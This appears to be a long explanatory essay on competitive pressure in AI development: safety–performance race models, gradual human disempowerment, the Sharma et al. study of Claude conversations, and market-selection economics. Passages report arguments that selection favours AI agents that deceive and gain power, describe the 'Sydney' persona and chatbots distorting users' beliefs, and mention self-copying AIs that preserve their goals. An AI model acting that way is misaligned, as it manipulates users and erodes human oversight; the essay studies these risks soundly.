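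His model also distinguishes the computing power given up from the time lost. If a laboratory halves the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, it takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the laboratory's stock of computing power keeps growing. That delay might be easy to accept in a long commercial competition, but it could lose the laboratory a close race.

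### When safety improves the product

So far, a safer system has always been slower to build or more expensive. Jensen and colleagues allow for other possibilities. Developers in their model divide computing power between performance, p, and safety, s, where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

p = BX_p^β and s = AX_s^α p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power spent on performance and safety, A and B measure productivity, and α and β set how quickly spending produces results. The important parameter is θ. If it is positive, better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If it is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and if it is negative, the two improve together. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low or negative when only safe systems sell. Their example is the self-driving car, since few people would buy a capable but dangerous one.

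Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 29 per cent when θ is 2 and rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second.

The parameter θ also affects whether a close race is dangerous. When θ is high, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both developers to neglect safety, whereas a very large subsidy to one developer lets it win and still take precautions. When θ is low, evenly matched developers can remain careful.

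Reducing the alignment tax does not necessarily reduce risk. The EA Forum credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing ways to pay the tax from ways to reduce it. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* illustrates a problem with relying on reduction alone. After a breakthrough that greatly lowers the tax, companies may still deploy systems as risky as before, because they can build more powerful systems at the old level of risk, much as a driver with better brakes can choose to drive faster.

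Penalties can change whether firms release early. In the example based on Choi and colleagues, both firms released early when a pioneer could keep 70 per cent of the market. Both would wait if a firm's loss from an unsafe release were 14 instead of 10. Liability works only if the firm survives to pay it, so it is better suited to harmful products than to a catastrophe that would destroy the firm and the courts.

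Careless developers may also bear more of the damage themselves. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers spend more and move more slowly, but unsafe ones risk a personal setback that wipes out their gains. If such setbacks are common enough, developers do better by being careful, even without a regulator. Caution gives a developer no such advantage over its rivals when a disaster would harm them all equally.

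### Three months or 3 per cent

A developer that would otherwise finish a race in two years takes 27 months if safety measures delay it by three months. If they instead permanently slow its work by 3 per cent, it takes 24.7 months, a delay of about three weeks.

Suppose the developer's rival is equally likely to finish at any time from a year before to a year after the developer's original date. Without precautions, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The one-time delay of three months reduces this to about 38 per cent, while the permanent 3 per cent reduction in speed reduces it only to 47 per cent.

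The order reverses if the competition lasts long enough. Two developers start at the same size, and the one without safety costs doubles every year. The table shows the safer developer's share of their combined size in three cases. In the last column, the safer developer spends 3 per cent of its sales on safety out of a surplus of 10 per cent, so its growth rate falls by 30 per cent.

| Years | Three-month delay | Growth rate 3% lower | Safety takes 3% of sales |
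|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 47% | 26% |
| 10 | 46% | 45% | 11% |
| 30 | 46% | 35% | 0.2% |

A developer whose growth rate is 3 per cent lower falls behind by 3 per cent of the time that has passed, so it is three months behind after eight years and four months. With thin margins, the permanent slowdown sets it back more than the one-time delay after only ten months.

A delay can also become a lasting slowdown. If a developer tests each new model for three months while already working on the next one, it stays three months behind. But if it can't begin the next model until the tests are finished, a model that used to take 12 months takes 15, and its progress is 20 per cent slower for as long as it keeps testing this way.

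## How could systems that ignore human values gradually displace those that serve them?

A firm that falls behind because of a costly safeguard can drop the safeguard rather than go bankrupt. If enough firms do this, concern for people could disappear from an industry even though nobody set out to harm anyone and every AI system did what its owner intended.

### Two firms that differ in one respect

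Two hypothetical freight brokers use the same AI system to choose carriers, set prices and settle customers' claims. At one firm, employees review every decision before it takes effect, while the other lets the AI act alone.

Suppose two rival firms each use an AI to make 100,000 decisions a year, and only one of them pays people to review every decision. Each review costs £2, so that firm spends £200,000 a year on reviews. At first the AI makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 decisions, and each mistake costs the firm £500. If the reviewers catch every mistake, they save the firm £500,000 a year, which leaves it £300,000 better off than its rival. But once the AI makes only one mistake in 1,000 decisions, the reviews save £50,000 a year and leave the firm £150,000 worse off than its rival.

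Suppose each mistake also costs someone outside the firm £5,000, for example when the AI rejects a small trader's valid claim. At one mistake in 1,000, the reviews cost £200,000 and prevent £550,000 of losses, but only £50,000 of those losses would have fallen on the firm. Competition therefore rewards the firm for dropping the reviews, even though their total benefit is nearly three times their cost.

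Displacement starts with variation in how the firms treat reviews. Selection through profit then favors the firm without reviews, because it can charge less and has more to reinvest. Other managers copy its methods easily, since a firm that already has the AI only has to switch off the approval step. In the end, the reviewing firm must stop reviewing, find customers who will pay extra for reviews, or shrink.

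A safeguard can disappear much faster when firms copy a competitor that dropped it than when that competitor outgrows them. If one firm in an industry of ten drops its reviews and the other nine follow within a year, the whole industry has stopped doing reviews before market shares have changed much, and an observer who watched only for bankruptcies would not notice.

Selection does not always favour systems that ignore human values. If courts made firms compensate outsiders in full, the reviews would save the reviewing firm £550,000 a year, and its rival would be under pressure to change. No court governs competition between states, and an army whose officers approve every strike may lose to one whose weapons fire on their own. Anyone who argues that systems serving human values will be displaced therefore has to give a reason to expect markets and wars to reward disregard for people.

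### Selection among AI systems

One proposed mechanism is natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that it operates on systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species typically have an advantage over altruistic ones. He expects competition among corporations and armed forces to produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power.

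"Selfish" here describes what a system does, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control, even if the AI was not aiming for that result. The biological examples include lions that kill infants and ants that enslave other ants.

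Such cases show that selection can produce selfishness, but it has also produced bees that pollinate flowers and sheep that grow more wool than they need. Sheep may be the better comparison, because people choose which AI systems to copy much as breeders choose which animals to mate. AI developers can also look for a harmful trait and try to train it away, whereas mutations arise at random.

When people design systems deliberately, variation comes from a different source, but the products still compete. A developer that removes a harmful but profitable trait is in the same position as the firm that reviews its decisions. Human choice doesn't guarantee a good result either, since competition for attention can lead to what the *Overview* calls a "survival of the most addictive" among products that people both design and choose.

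Hendrycks himself proposes careful design of AI agents' motivations, constraints on their actions and institutions that encourage cooperation, and he doesn't claim that selfish AI is inevitable. The objection from design refutes only that claim. Pressure towards selfish AI remains, and its strength depends on what buyers reward and how well developers can detect harmful traits.

### What competition might strip away

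Nick Bostrom worried that competition could remove almost everything that makes life worth living. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) imagines a world of uploads, which are software copies of human minds. In one scenario, the uploads replace their mental functions one by one with standard modules that perform better. Eventually an advanced economy carries on with nobody conscious in it.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds may remain conscious but do nothing except work. He suggested that humour, dance and art evolved partly as displays of qualities that are otherwise hard to judge, such as health and intelligence. Minds that could inspect one another's abilities directly would not need such displays, and those that gave them up would have more time to work and copy themselves.

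Carlsmith thinks consciousness might be harder to remove than the first scenario suggests. Perhaps any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world is conscious, in which case competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help an agent win. He regards this as an open question. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and he doubts that the advantages of cooperation would lead agents to be kind to the weak.

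### Companies that stop needing people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied a similar argument to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story of a "production web", companies automate their management and operations because this makes them faster, and they start to prefer trading with one another. In the freight example, a carrier's AI might get an answer within a second from the firm without reviews but wait until the next day for one from the firm with reviews. It would then offer its lorries to the faster firm first, and the slower firm would lose suppliers as well as customers.

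Eventually the automated companies can get everything they need from one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later account by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the companies then have no economic incentive to protect human well-being. People never agree on when to slow the process down or by how much. In the 2021 version, the companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. No AI has to plot against anyone, and if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place.

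In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI, in addition to the risk from other AI dangers. He thought most of this risk fell between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and although the production web explains how such an extinction could happen, it gives no way to calculate a probability.

### Who works, who decides and who benefits

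An economy could run without human workers and still serve people, if people owned the companies and the companies followed their wishes. Carlsmith's talk separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. For example, when parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit, even if the parents would be bad at guarding.

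Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every kind of work once technology is advanced enough. Human priests and poets, whom people sometimes cite as exceptions, would stay in demand only if someone who wants them still has money to pay. But uncompetitive labour does not by itself imply uncompetitive values. Human values could remain competitive if each person had an AI assistant that earned money, fought off threats and brought back resources for that person to use, though Carlsmith calls this a strange picture with many problems.

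Human values may carry a *value cost*, a competitive disadvantage that comes from their content even when AI systems pursue them faithfully. For example, a freight firm bears a value cost if it reviews decisions for the sake of outsiders. Carlsmith thinks value costs most clearly explain why people still find gradual disempowerment frightening when they imagine that technical alignment has succeeded. Whether people with good values can avoid these costs by copying their rivals is a separate question.

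Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have kept control over the economy, the state and culture largely because none of these could run without human work. If so, people who lose their role as workers may also lose much of their power to decide what the work is for.

### The economy

People influence the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose an employer, but Kulveit and colleagues think the influence they exert without trying is more important. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work, people will lose that income unless some other arrangement replaces their wages.

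Firms have reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Expectations can speed up the process. If students think AI will soon settle all insurance and freight claims, few will train as assessors, and a firm that offers human review may be unable to find staff even if customers later ask for it.

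In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose people receive all income today. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would receive only 2 per cent of the total. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be almost free while food and housing became unaffordable.

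But if the freight firm's profits go to human shareholders who spend them, replacing workers with AI only moves spending from one group of people to another. People as a whole still decide what the economy produces, however unequal their shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they expect decisions to pass to AI systems anyway, because AI labour will be too fast, extensive and complex for owners to supervise closely.

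They also cite a comparison by the writer Beren Millidge with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This is weak evidence that human owners would lose out to machines, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and held much of their wealth in land. Someone who owned a small part of every company, including the new ones, would do much better. Human owners as a group could still fall behind if they spent more of their returns than AI-run firms did, or if the fastest-growing firms never sold them shares. They could also lose their property altogether if the state stopped protecting it.

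### The state

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to provide public education and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

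AI could put every government in a similar position. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace officers who might refuse an order or join a revolt. AI systems could also write laws too complex for citizens to understand. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Established institutions can therefore survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't infer from its example what would happen if a government didn't need them at all.

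### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them. If AI systems could create, select and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could thrive without healthy human followers.

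An early example of culture that no longer needs human hosts is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney is only a partial example, since it did little harm and spread largely because people found it interesting.

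People may also choose AI over other people because it offers patience and affection that are otherwise hard to find. Human culture could then flourish while having little influence over the wider world, a result Kulveit and colleagues compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

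### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data on how people defer to AI, drawn from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation would count as severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They call these ratings disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

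| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
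| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

Low rates can still affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. In some real cases, users sent their partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then immediately regretted it.

The exact rates are uncertain. The AI's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the human ratings were evenly spread, random guesses would pass it about 62 per cent of the time. False alarms also matter because real cases are so rare. If the AI wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of the cases it counted as severe belief distortion would be false alarms. On the other hand, the study misses users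 who came to harm and never told Claude about it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, though the reason is unclear. New models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in them.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. This result bears most directly on the selection argument, because a developer that trained its AI to win approval might strengthen the behaviour that weakens users' judgement. However, in a separate small test, the researchers used a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people will like and can provide a training signal, to choose among up to 32 possible answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not make disempowering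 answers much more or less common.

The study provides very little evidence about whether AI is displacing people across a civilisation. It covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately. It doesn't measure who earns income, commands soldiers or controls companies. Someone could hold accurate beliefs, act on their own values and still lose their job and political influence.

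Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people who work alone, and that if the people in those teams defer to the AI, important work may drift away from human values. Testing this would require different data. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### How losses could spread

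Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that could let the state correct a harmful economy, or voters correct a harmful state, can also spread the damage. For decades the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same to prevent limits on AI, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

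Remedies can also move the problem from one area to another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. People can then keep buying what they want, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. If the state is also given power to control harmful AI-made media, it gains influence over what citizens hear and believe.

An income may not be enough to preserve people's influence, but that does not make redistribution a mistake. A citizen with an income and a weakened vote is better off than one with neither. Shares in AI companies might create less dependence than monthly payments, although a government could still seize them.

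A law could protect human roles by requiring both freight firms to review their decisions, which would remove the unreviewed firm's advantage at home. But the more the reviews cost, the more a firm would gain by evading the law, perhaps by hiring reviewers who approve everything without reading it. A foreign firm not bound by the law could also undercut both. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

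### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He reads their scenario as including only feedback that makes matters worse and omitting the strikes, protests and political movements that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked.

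Jedlička's examples of resistance to technology include the Luddites, who broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose union demanded limits on AI in 2023. He thinks AI could provoke stronger resistance than earlier machines did, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over might act early enough to prevent it. Jedlička calls a social upheaval of this kind a *social singularity*, and says it could come before any great breakthrough in AI.

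Kulveit and colleagues consider opposing forces, including checks and balances, regulation, revolution and taxes on AI revenue, and give reasons why each might fail. But Jedlička is right that they say little about how political movements form or what such movements might achieve. He also concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest began.

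The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than its strength. A strike works when employers need the strikers, and a protest is more dangerous to a government that relies on human police. People have most of this leverage before AI systems replace them, when the harm may still look small. Resistance is most likely to succeed if it produces laws, property rights or institutions that outlast that leverage.

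Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence. But a country that can deter an attack and obtain the supplies it needs could keep people in charge for a long time, even if it grows more slowly than its rivals. Disempowerment would become global only if every such country gave up its limits or lost its independence.

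## Which traits survive long competition in markets?

Human owners may fall behind AI-run firms that save more. This risk is one case of a question economists have studied, which is who still has wealth after a very long competition. They have proved that in one idealised kind of market, the survivors are the traders with the best combination of patience and accurate beliefs. This result is narrower than the claim, which many economists have assumed, that rational firms and investors survive.

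### Profit without planning

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can select among firms even if they don't know how to maximise profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their actions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

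On Alchian's view, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, and it may still fall far short of the best it could do. Alchian also gave a large role to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. The age of a firm or a family fortune is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we know how many others started.

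Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He wrote that a business that behaves as if it were maximising its returns will gain the resources to expand, while one that doesn't will shrink unless outsiders support it. He concluded that economists could reasonably treat firms as profit maximisers. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who quote the passage in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), call the general idea that markets move resources towards rational decision-makers the *market-selection hypothesis*.

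Later work on firms supports only part of Friedman's claim. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, and profit maximisers come to dominate. But that model holds prices fixed. When prices respond to firms' growth, the most profitable firm at current prices may not remain so after it expands, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

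In Dutta and Radner's (1999) model, a firm that maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners will almost certainly go bankrupt given unlimited time, because it keeps only limited reserves and a long enough run of losses will exhaust them. A firm that keeps larger reserves can last longer, even though its owners would prefer the dividends.

### The survival index

The most precise results concern investors. Blume and Easley (1992) found that, among traders who all save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecasters may not win. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that accurate forecasters prosper if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in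 *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a much wider class of economies and allowed patience to differ.

The simplest version of their result rests on these assumptions:

- A finite number of traders live for ever. Each maximises the expected sum of her future satisfaction from consumption, using her own beliefs and a fixed *discount factor*, β, between 0 and 1. The discount factor is the weight she gives to satisfaction one period later.
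- Satisfaction rises smoothly with consumption. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Every trader receives some income in every period. The economy's total income always stays between two fixed positive limits.
- Markets are *complete*, meaning that for every possible event, traders can buy a security that pays out only if the event happens.
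- Events are independent from one period to the next, and their probabilities never change. Each trader knows this but has her own fixed estimate of the probabilities, which never gives zero to something possible.

The cost of a mistaken belief is its *relative entropy* from the truth. If event s has true probability p_s and a trader believes it to be q_s, her relative entropy is the sum, over all possible events, of p_s log(p_s/q_s), using natural logarithms. It is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Her *survival index* combines this with her patience:

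survival index = log β − relative entropy

A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's will almost certainly *vanish*, meaning her consumption falls towards zero. Her attitude to risk doesn't change this. Neither does a regular income, because complete markets let her sell it in advance. An impatient trader sells it to consume more now, and a mistaken one bets it on events that are less likely than she thinks.

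### A bet on a fair coin

Suppose Anna and Ben trade securities that pay out on each toss of a fair coin. Anna correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 60 per cent. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich they are. Each therefore consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period and divides the rest among the securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails.

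If Anna and Ben are equally patient, heads multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Anna's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One of each, in either order, leaves him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of his former relative wealth. He therefore loses about 2 per cent per toss on average, which matches his relative entropy:

0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

If Anna and Ben start with the same amount, Anna has 7.7 times as much as Ben after 50 heads and 50 tails. Ben will be ahead after 100 tosses if at least 56 are heads, which has a chance of about 14 per cent. After 1,000 tosses, his chance of being ahead is less than one in a thousand.

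Differences in patience work the same way, but their effect doesn't depend on luck. If two traders have equally accurate beliefs and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.96, the more patient trader's consumption grows relative to the other's by a factor of 0.97/0.96 each period, or about 2.8 over 100 periods. The table compares several traders with Anna, assuming that each starts with the same consumption as she does and that half of the 100 tosses are heads.

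| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index | Consumption after 100 periods, relative to Anna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (Anna) | 50% | −0.030 | 100% |
| 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 | 12% |
| 0.97 (Ben) | 60% | −0.051 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 60% | −0.025 | 165% |

Ben's mistake costs him about as much as a discount factor of 0.95 would. The trader in the last row makes the same mistake but is patient enough to beat Anna. If these were the only traders, he would eventually own nearly everything, and the market price would settle at his mistaken estimate of 60 per cent.

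Selection can make prices less accurate even when everyone is equally patient. In this example, the price of a bet on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If two equally rich traders put the chance of heads at 45 and 60 per cent, the price implies 52.5 per cent, which is closer to the truth than either belief. As the trader who believes 45 per cent takes over the market, the implied chance falls to 45 per cent. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that, in market-selection models, opposite errors no longer cancel out when the most accurate trader takes over.

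If two traders have equal discount factors, and one puts the chance at 40 per cent and the other at 60, their indices are the same and neither trader vanishes. But according to QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, each trader's share in such a tie swings forever between values near zero and near one.

Traders who all use Bayes' rule and will eventually find the truth can also differ in how long they last. Blume and Easley find that those who consider more complicated theories, and so have more unknown quantities to estimate, learn more slowly and gradually vanish. With one extra quantity to estimate, a trader's relative consumption falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a tenfold drop from its level in period 100 takes until period 10,000.

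### Spending now or saving for later

Anyone who spends money on present welfare gives up some future share to those who save. If two charitable foundations start equally rich and earn the same return, but one gives away 5 per cent of its wealth every year and the other 3 per cent, the first will have an eighth as much as the second after a century. The first may still have done more good, for example by paying for vaccines while a disease was spreading.

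Concern for distant outcomes has the opposite effect. Someone who cares nearly as much about people living in 500 years as about people alive today has a discount factor close to 1, and so an advantage over someone who mainly wants comfort now. The index doesn't include what she plans to do with the money, so a trader who saves to protect forests and one who saves to build monuments to himself have the same chance of survival if they are equally patient and well informed. Under the benchmark's assumptions, good values are therefore a disadvantage only if they require spending now or believing something false, which fits Paul Christiano's view that good values can compete.

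The assumption that total income stays within fixed limits is important here, because a growing economy adds another trait to the index. Suppose a trader's satisfaction from consuming c is c^δ/δ, where δ is below 1 and a lower δ means that extra consumption loses its appeal sooner. Logarithmic utility is the case in which δ is zero. In an economy whose total income grows at rate g, Blume and Easley show that the index becomes:

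log β − relative entropy + δg

At 3 per cent growth, a trader with δ = −1 has an index 0.03 lower than a trader with logarithmic utility, which is a larger handicap than Ben's mistake about the coin. The handicap arises because someone whose wants are nearly satisfied has less reason to save for a future in which he expects to be rich anyway. If the economy doubled every year, the handicap would be 0.69, far larger than any ordinary difference in patience. Rapid growth would therefore favour traders who always want more. Many people's personal wants probably fade as they become richer, so they could be at a disadvantage against AI systems, or other people, whose goals always need more resources.

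### Where selection breaks down

Anna gains on Ben because she can bet against him. Blume and Easley constructed an example in which such bets are impossible. Two equally patient traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money each period. The first trader knows this, while the second wrongly expects his money to triple. The first saves a quarter of his wealth each period, and the second saves three-eighths because he expects a better return.

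Both earn the same actual return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half in each period relative to the other trader's. They begin with equal wealth, but nine periods later the trader with correct beliefs has only 2.5 per cent of their combined total. Yet a quarter is the right amount for him to save, given the true return. If he could also buy a security that paid out when the asset merely doubled, the optimist would sell it to him cheaply and lose money. In a more elaborate version of the example, adding the missing securities does make the optimist vanish.

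The example depends on how traders respond to higher expected returns. With logarithmic utility, expected returns don't affect how much traders save, and Blume and Easley note Sandroni's point that accurate traders with this utility have an advantage even in incomplete markets. But a patient trader with correct beliefs can still be driven out, as Beker and Chattopadhyay (2006) found in a case with only money and one risky asset.

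Real markets are incomplete, especially for the distant future. No widely traded security pays out in 2150 if a particular technology has become dangerous by then. People with accurate beliefs about such risks have few ways to profit from those beliefs, while optimists can grow richer by investing more.

*Noise traders* trade on information unrelated to an asset's value. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that overconfident noise traders could survive as a group, because they take more risk and earn higher average returns. Most would eventually fail, but a few lucky ones might grow fast enough to raise the group's share of total wealth.

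A coin model from Blume and Easley's reply shows the flaw in this argument. Each trader bets on a separate coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and every pound on the correct side returns two. A careful trader puts 60 per cent of her money on heads and 40 per cent on tails, and gains 4 per cent per toss on average. A reckless trader puts 90 per cent on heads and 10 per cent on tails, and gains 16 per cent on average. But after ten tosses with six heads, the careful trader is 22 per cent richer, while the reckless one has lost about 95 per cent of his money.

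The reckless trader's high average comes from a few big winners. If a million people bet his way, after ten tosses they would together have about 4.4 times their original wealth, while a million careful traders would have 1.5 times theirs. About 85 per cent of the reckless group's money would belong to the 5 per cent who had thrown nine or ten heads. As the tosses continue, even these winners start to lose, and in any group of fixed size the reckless traders' share of the wealth eventually falls towards zero. A large reckless group can still lead for many rounds, which might be long enough for one of its members to win a timing contest.

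### Wealth that moves without trade

In the benchmark, wealth changes hands only through voluntary trade. It leaves out taxes, theft and war, which can easily outweigh differences in the index. If a government took 2 per cent of Anna's wealth every year and none of Ben's, it would cancel almost all the advantage she gains from her accurate beliefs. An owner who has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything to thieves or an invading army has a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a century, and less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping it for 500 years. Patience alone doesn't reduce that risk, and large savings may attract attackers.

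Inheritance also matters because real people die. If a fortune passes in equal parts to two heirs every 30 years, each heir's portion shrinks by about 2.3 per cent a year relative to an undivided fortune. The family as a whole may lose nothing, but its branches can have different aims. Preferences can also change between generations, so a founder with a discount factor of 0.99 might have heirs with a discount factor of 0.95, who would spend the fortune faster than Anna spends hers.

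Some institutions come closer to the trader who lives forever with the same preferences. A foundation's charter can limit spending, though its trustees may reinterpret it. An AI system that could copy itself and preserve its goals would come closer still. If such systems could own property securely, the effects of small differences in their patience would have much longer to accumulate than they usually do between human families.

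### Does surviving wealth serve anyone well?

A trader who vanishes because she is impatient still gets what she wanted, since she chose to consume more early and less later. A survivor's large fortune doesn't show that she has had a better life or that the money has helped anyone. The benchmark also has only one consumption good and ignores harm to outsiders, so it cannot distinguish a useful factory from one that poisons a river.

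Traders who vanish because of mistaken beliefs have a stronger complaint, since they would have chosen differently if they had known the truth. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) compare the plans traders approve in advance with the plans that would be best for them given the true probabilities. In one example, two traders with logarithmic utility disagree about which of two events will happen, and each gives a different event a 60 per cent chance. Total consumption is 1 either way. In a complete market, each trader arranges to consume 0.6 if the event he thinks more likely happens and 0.4 if the other does.

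Both expect to gain from this bet. But if the events are equally likely, both would be better off with a guaranteed 0.5, and the same is true whenever the true probability of either event is between about 45 and 55 per cent. Outside that range, one of the bettors benefits from the bet.

Blume and colleagues also prove that if traders are equally patient, no one's consumption falls towards zero under a plan that is optimal under the true probabilities and gives everyone something to begin with. In a complete market, however, traders with less accurate beliefs lose almost everything. The bets that select for accuracy can therefore ruin people who would have refused them with better information.

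Their simulations test borrowing limits and trading costs as ways to prevent this. Some restrictions do better than complete markets across much of the range of conditions tested, but which ones help depends on the true probabilities, which a regulator may know no better than traders do. Restrictions on betting also let people with mistaken beliefs keep more wealth, and therefore more influence over prices and investment.

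## Can people with good values copy whatever strategy wins?

In the idealised market, a trader who saves to protect forests does as well as an equally patient one who saves to build monuments, because both can follow the same investment plan until they spend the money. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) makes a similar claim about power in general. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has one that gains about as much.

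The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. She wouldn't need to watch the second player to do this. Christiano likewise imagined an aligned AI finding good plans by the same methods as an unaligned one, not by watching and imitating it.

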